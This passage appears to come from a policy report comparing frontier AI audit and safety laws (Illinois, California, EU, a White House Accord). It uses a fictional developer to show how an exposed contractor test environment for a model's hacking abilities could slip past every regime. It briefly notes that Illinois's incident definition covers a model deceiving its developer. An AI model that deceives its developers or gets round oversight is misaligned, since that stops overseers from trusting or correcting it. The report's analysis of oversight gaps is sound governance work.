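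| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor assesses whether senior staff have responsibility and power; no public names | No, only methods and the kind of information reviewed | Not named | No financial interests or fees tied to results; the developer chooses and pays | The developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | No | No | Not named; reviewers propose their own methods | No control by the company or fees tied to results | No new liability; a reviewer can lose state recognition |
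| California AB 1405 | No | None in the official summary | None in the official summary | No interests that impair objectivity; no job-seeking during the audit | The auditor can lose registration and face referral to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code | Internal roles, without public names | Reasons for missing outside tests go to the AI Office | Not named | Developer usually chooses; the Commission can appoint its own experts | The developer: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
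| White House Accord | A board committee | No | Not named | "Independent", without a definition | Nobody |

Lawmakers have borrowed much more from auditing's rules on conflicts of interest, which are easier to explain to voters, than from its rules on scope. But a reviewer with no conflict can still skip the problem that causes an accident, and only California's two laws include any consequences for the reviewer.

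### Complying with every text

Suppose Calder, the fictional developer, earns $800 million a year and releases a new model in March 2029, when all of these laws apply in their present form. In January a contractor tests the model's hacking skills, as Irregular did for several developers in 2026. The contractor's test environment is open to the internet by mistake.

- Calder's framework covers every subject that Illinois lists, including the internal use of its models. None of those subjects is specifically the isolation of a contractor's test environment, and Calder doesn't mention it.
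- Illinois doesn't count giving a model to a third party for evaluation as deployment, so Calder owes no transparency report in January.
- The annual auditor, who is on California's register, finds that Calder did everything its framework describes.
- Outside evaluators test the model's abilities, as the EU Code expects. They study how well it can hack, in their own environment.
- An evaluator working under the Accord confirms that Calder's monitoring works as intended. The Accord promises monitoring "during training and deployment", and Calder considers a contractor's test before release to be neither.

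All these people can do their jobs honestly without anybody checking the contractor's network. If the model breaks into a company, Calder may not have to report it to Illinois. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, but not in tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Anthropic's 2026 breaches probably would not have met this definition.

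The Illinois audit has the best chance of catching the problem, because the auditor must assess whether senior staff are responsible for how employees and contractors implement the controls. A good auditor would ask who is responsible for the contractor's environment, and a failure to answer would be informative. But an auditor who reads the requirement literally would not pursue the question, because the framework doesn't mention isolation.

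Model updates leave another gap. Illinois requires a company's framework to explain how it decides that a modified model is different enough to need new disclosures. If Calder updated its model every month and never considered a change substantial, it could go a year without a new report. The auditor would check whether Calder had followed its own test and find that it had.

The Illinois audit report would fix much of this if it also listed the matters relevant to catastrophic risk that the auditor did not examine and named the person responsible for each. From January 2029, the state's emergency agency must publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law, which would be a natural place to propose these additions.

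### Steps taken by December 2026

The Accord's effect on Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most active developers, is hard to measure. Both brought in embedded evaluators in the weeks after signing, but Eastland notes that both had already committed to independent evaluators. Both also already had a board safety committee. Meta and xAI would be a better test because they had promised less.

Professional bodies have started to offer more standardised reviews. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly tests suit software that changes every few weeks much better than an annual audit does. However, a certificate for business agents doesn't address most of the risks in a frontier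 developer's risk report.

In Illinois, the rules on disclosure statements and whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, and those on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster advises developers to identify possible auditors before then. California may offer them little help, because its criteria for recognising reviewers are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin, and its register of auditors may not open until a year later. The first Illinois audits could easily go to firms that no public body has assessed.

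The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a pending bill in Congress that would have the federal government license reviewers and require each very large developer to retain one. The reviewer would assess whether the developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the Illinois audit mostly does not cover. Developers that broke the bill's disclosure rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. DLA Piper reports that two other federal legislators, one from each party, have drafted a bill with a similar licensing scheme, and that Virginia has ordered a study of such a scheme.

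Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own rules only if that law requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, so a federal law without audits may leave the Illinois requirement in place. California and New York attached no such condition. Congress could still override the Illinois law, and if it did so without requiring audits, no American developer would have a legal duty to hire an auditor.
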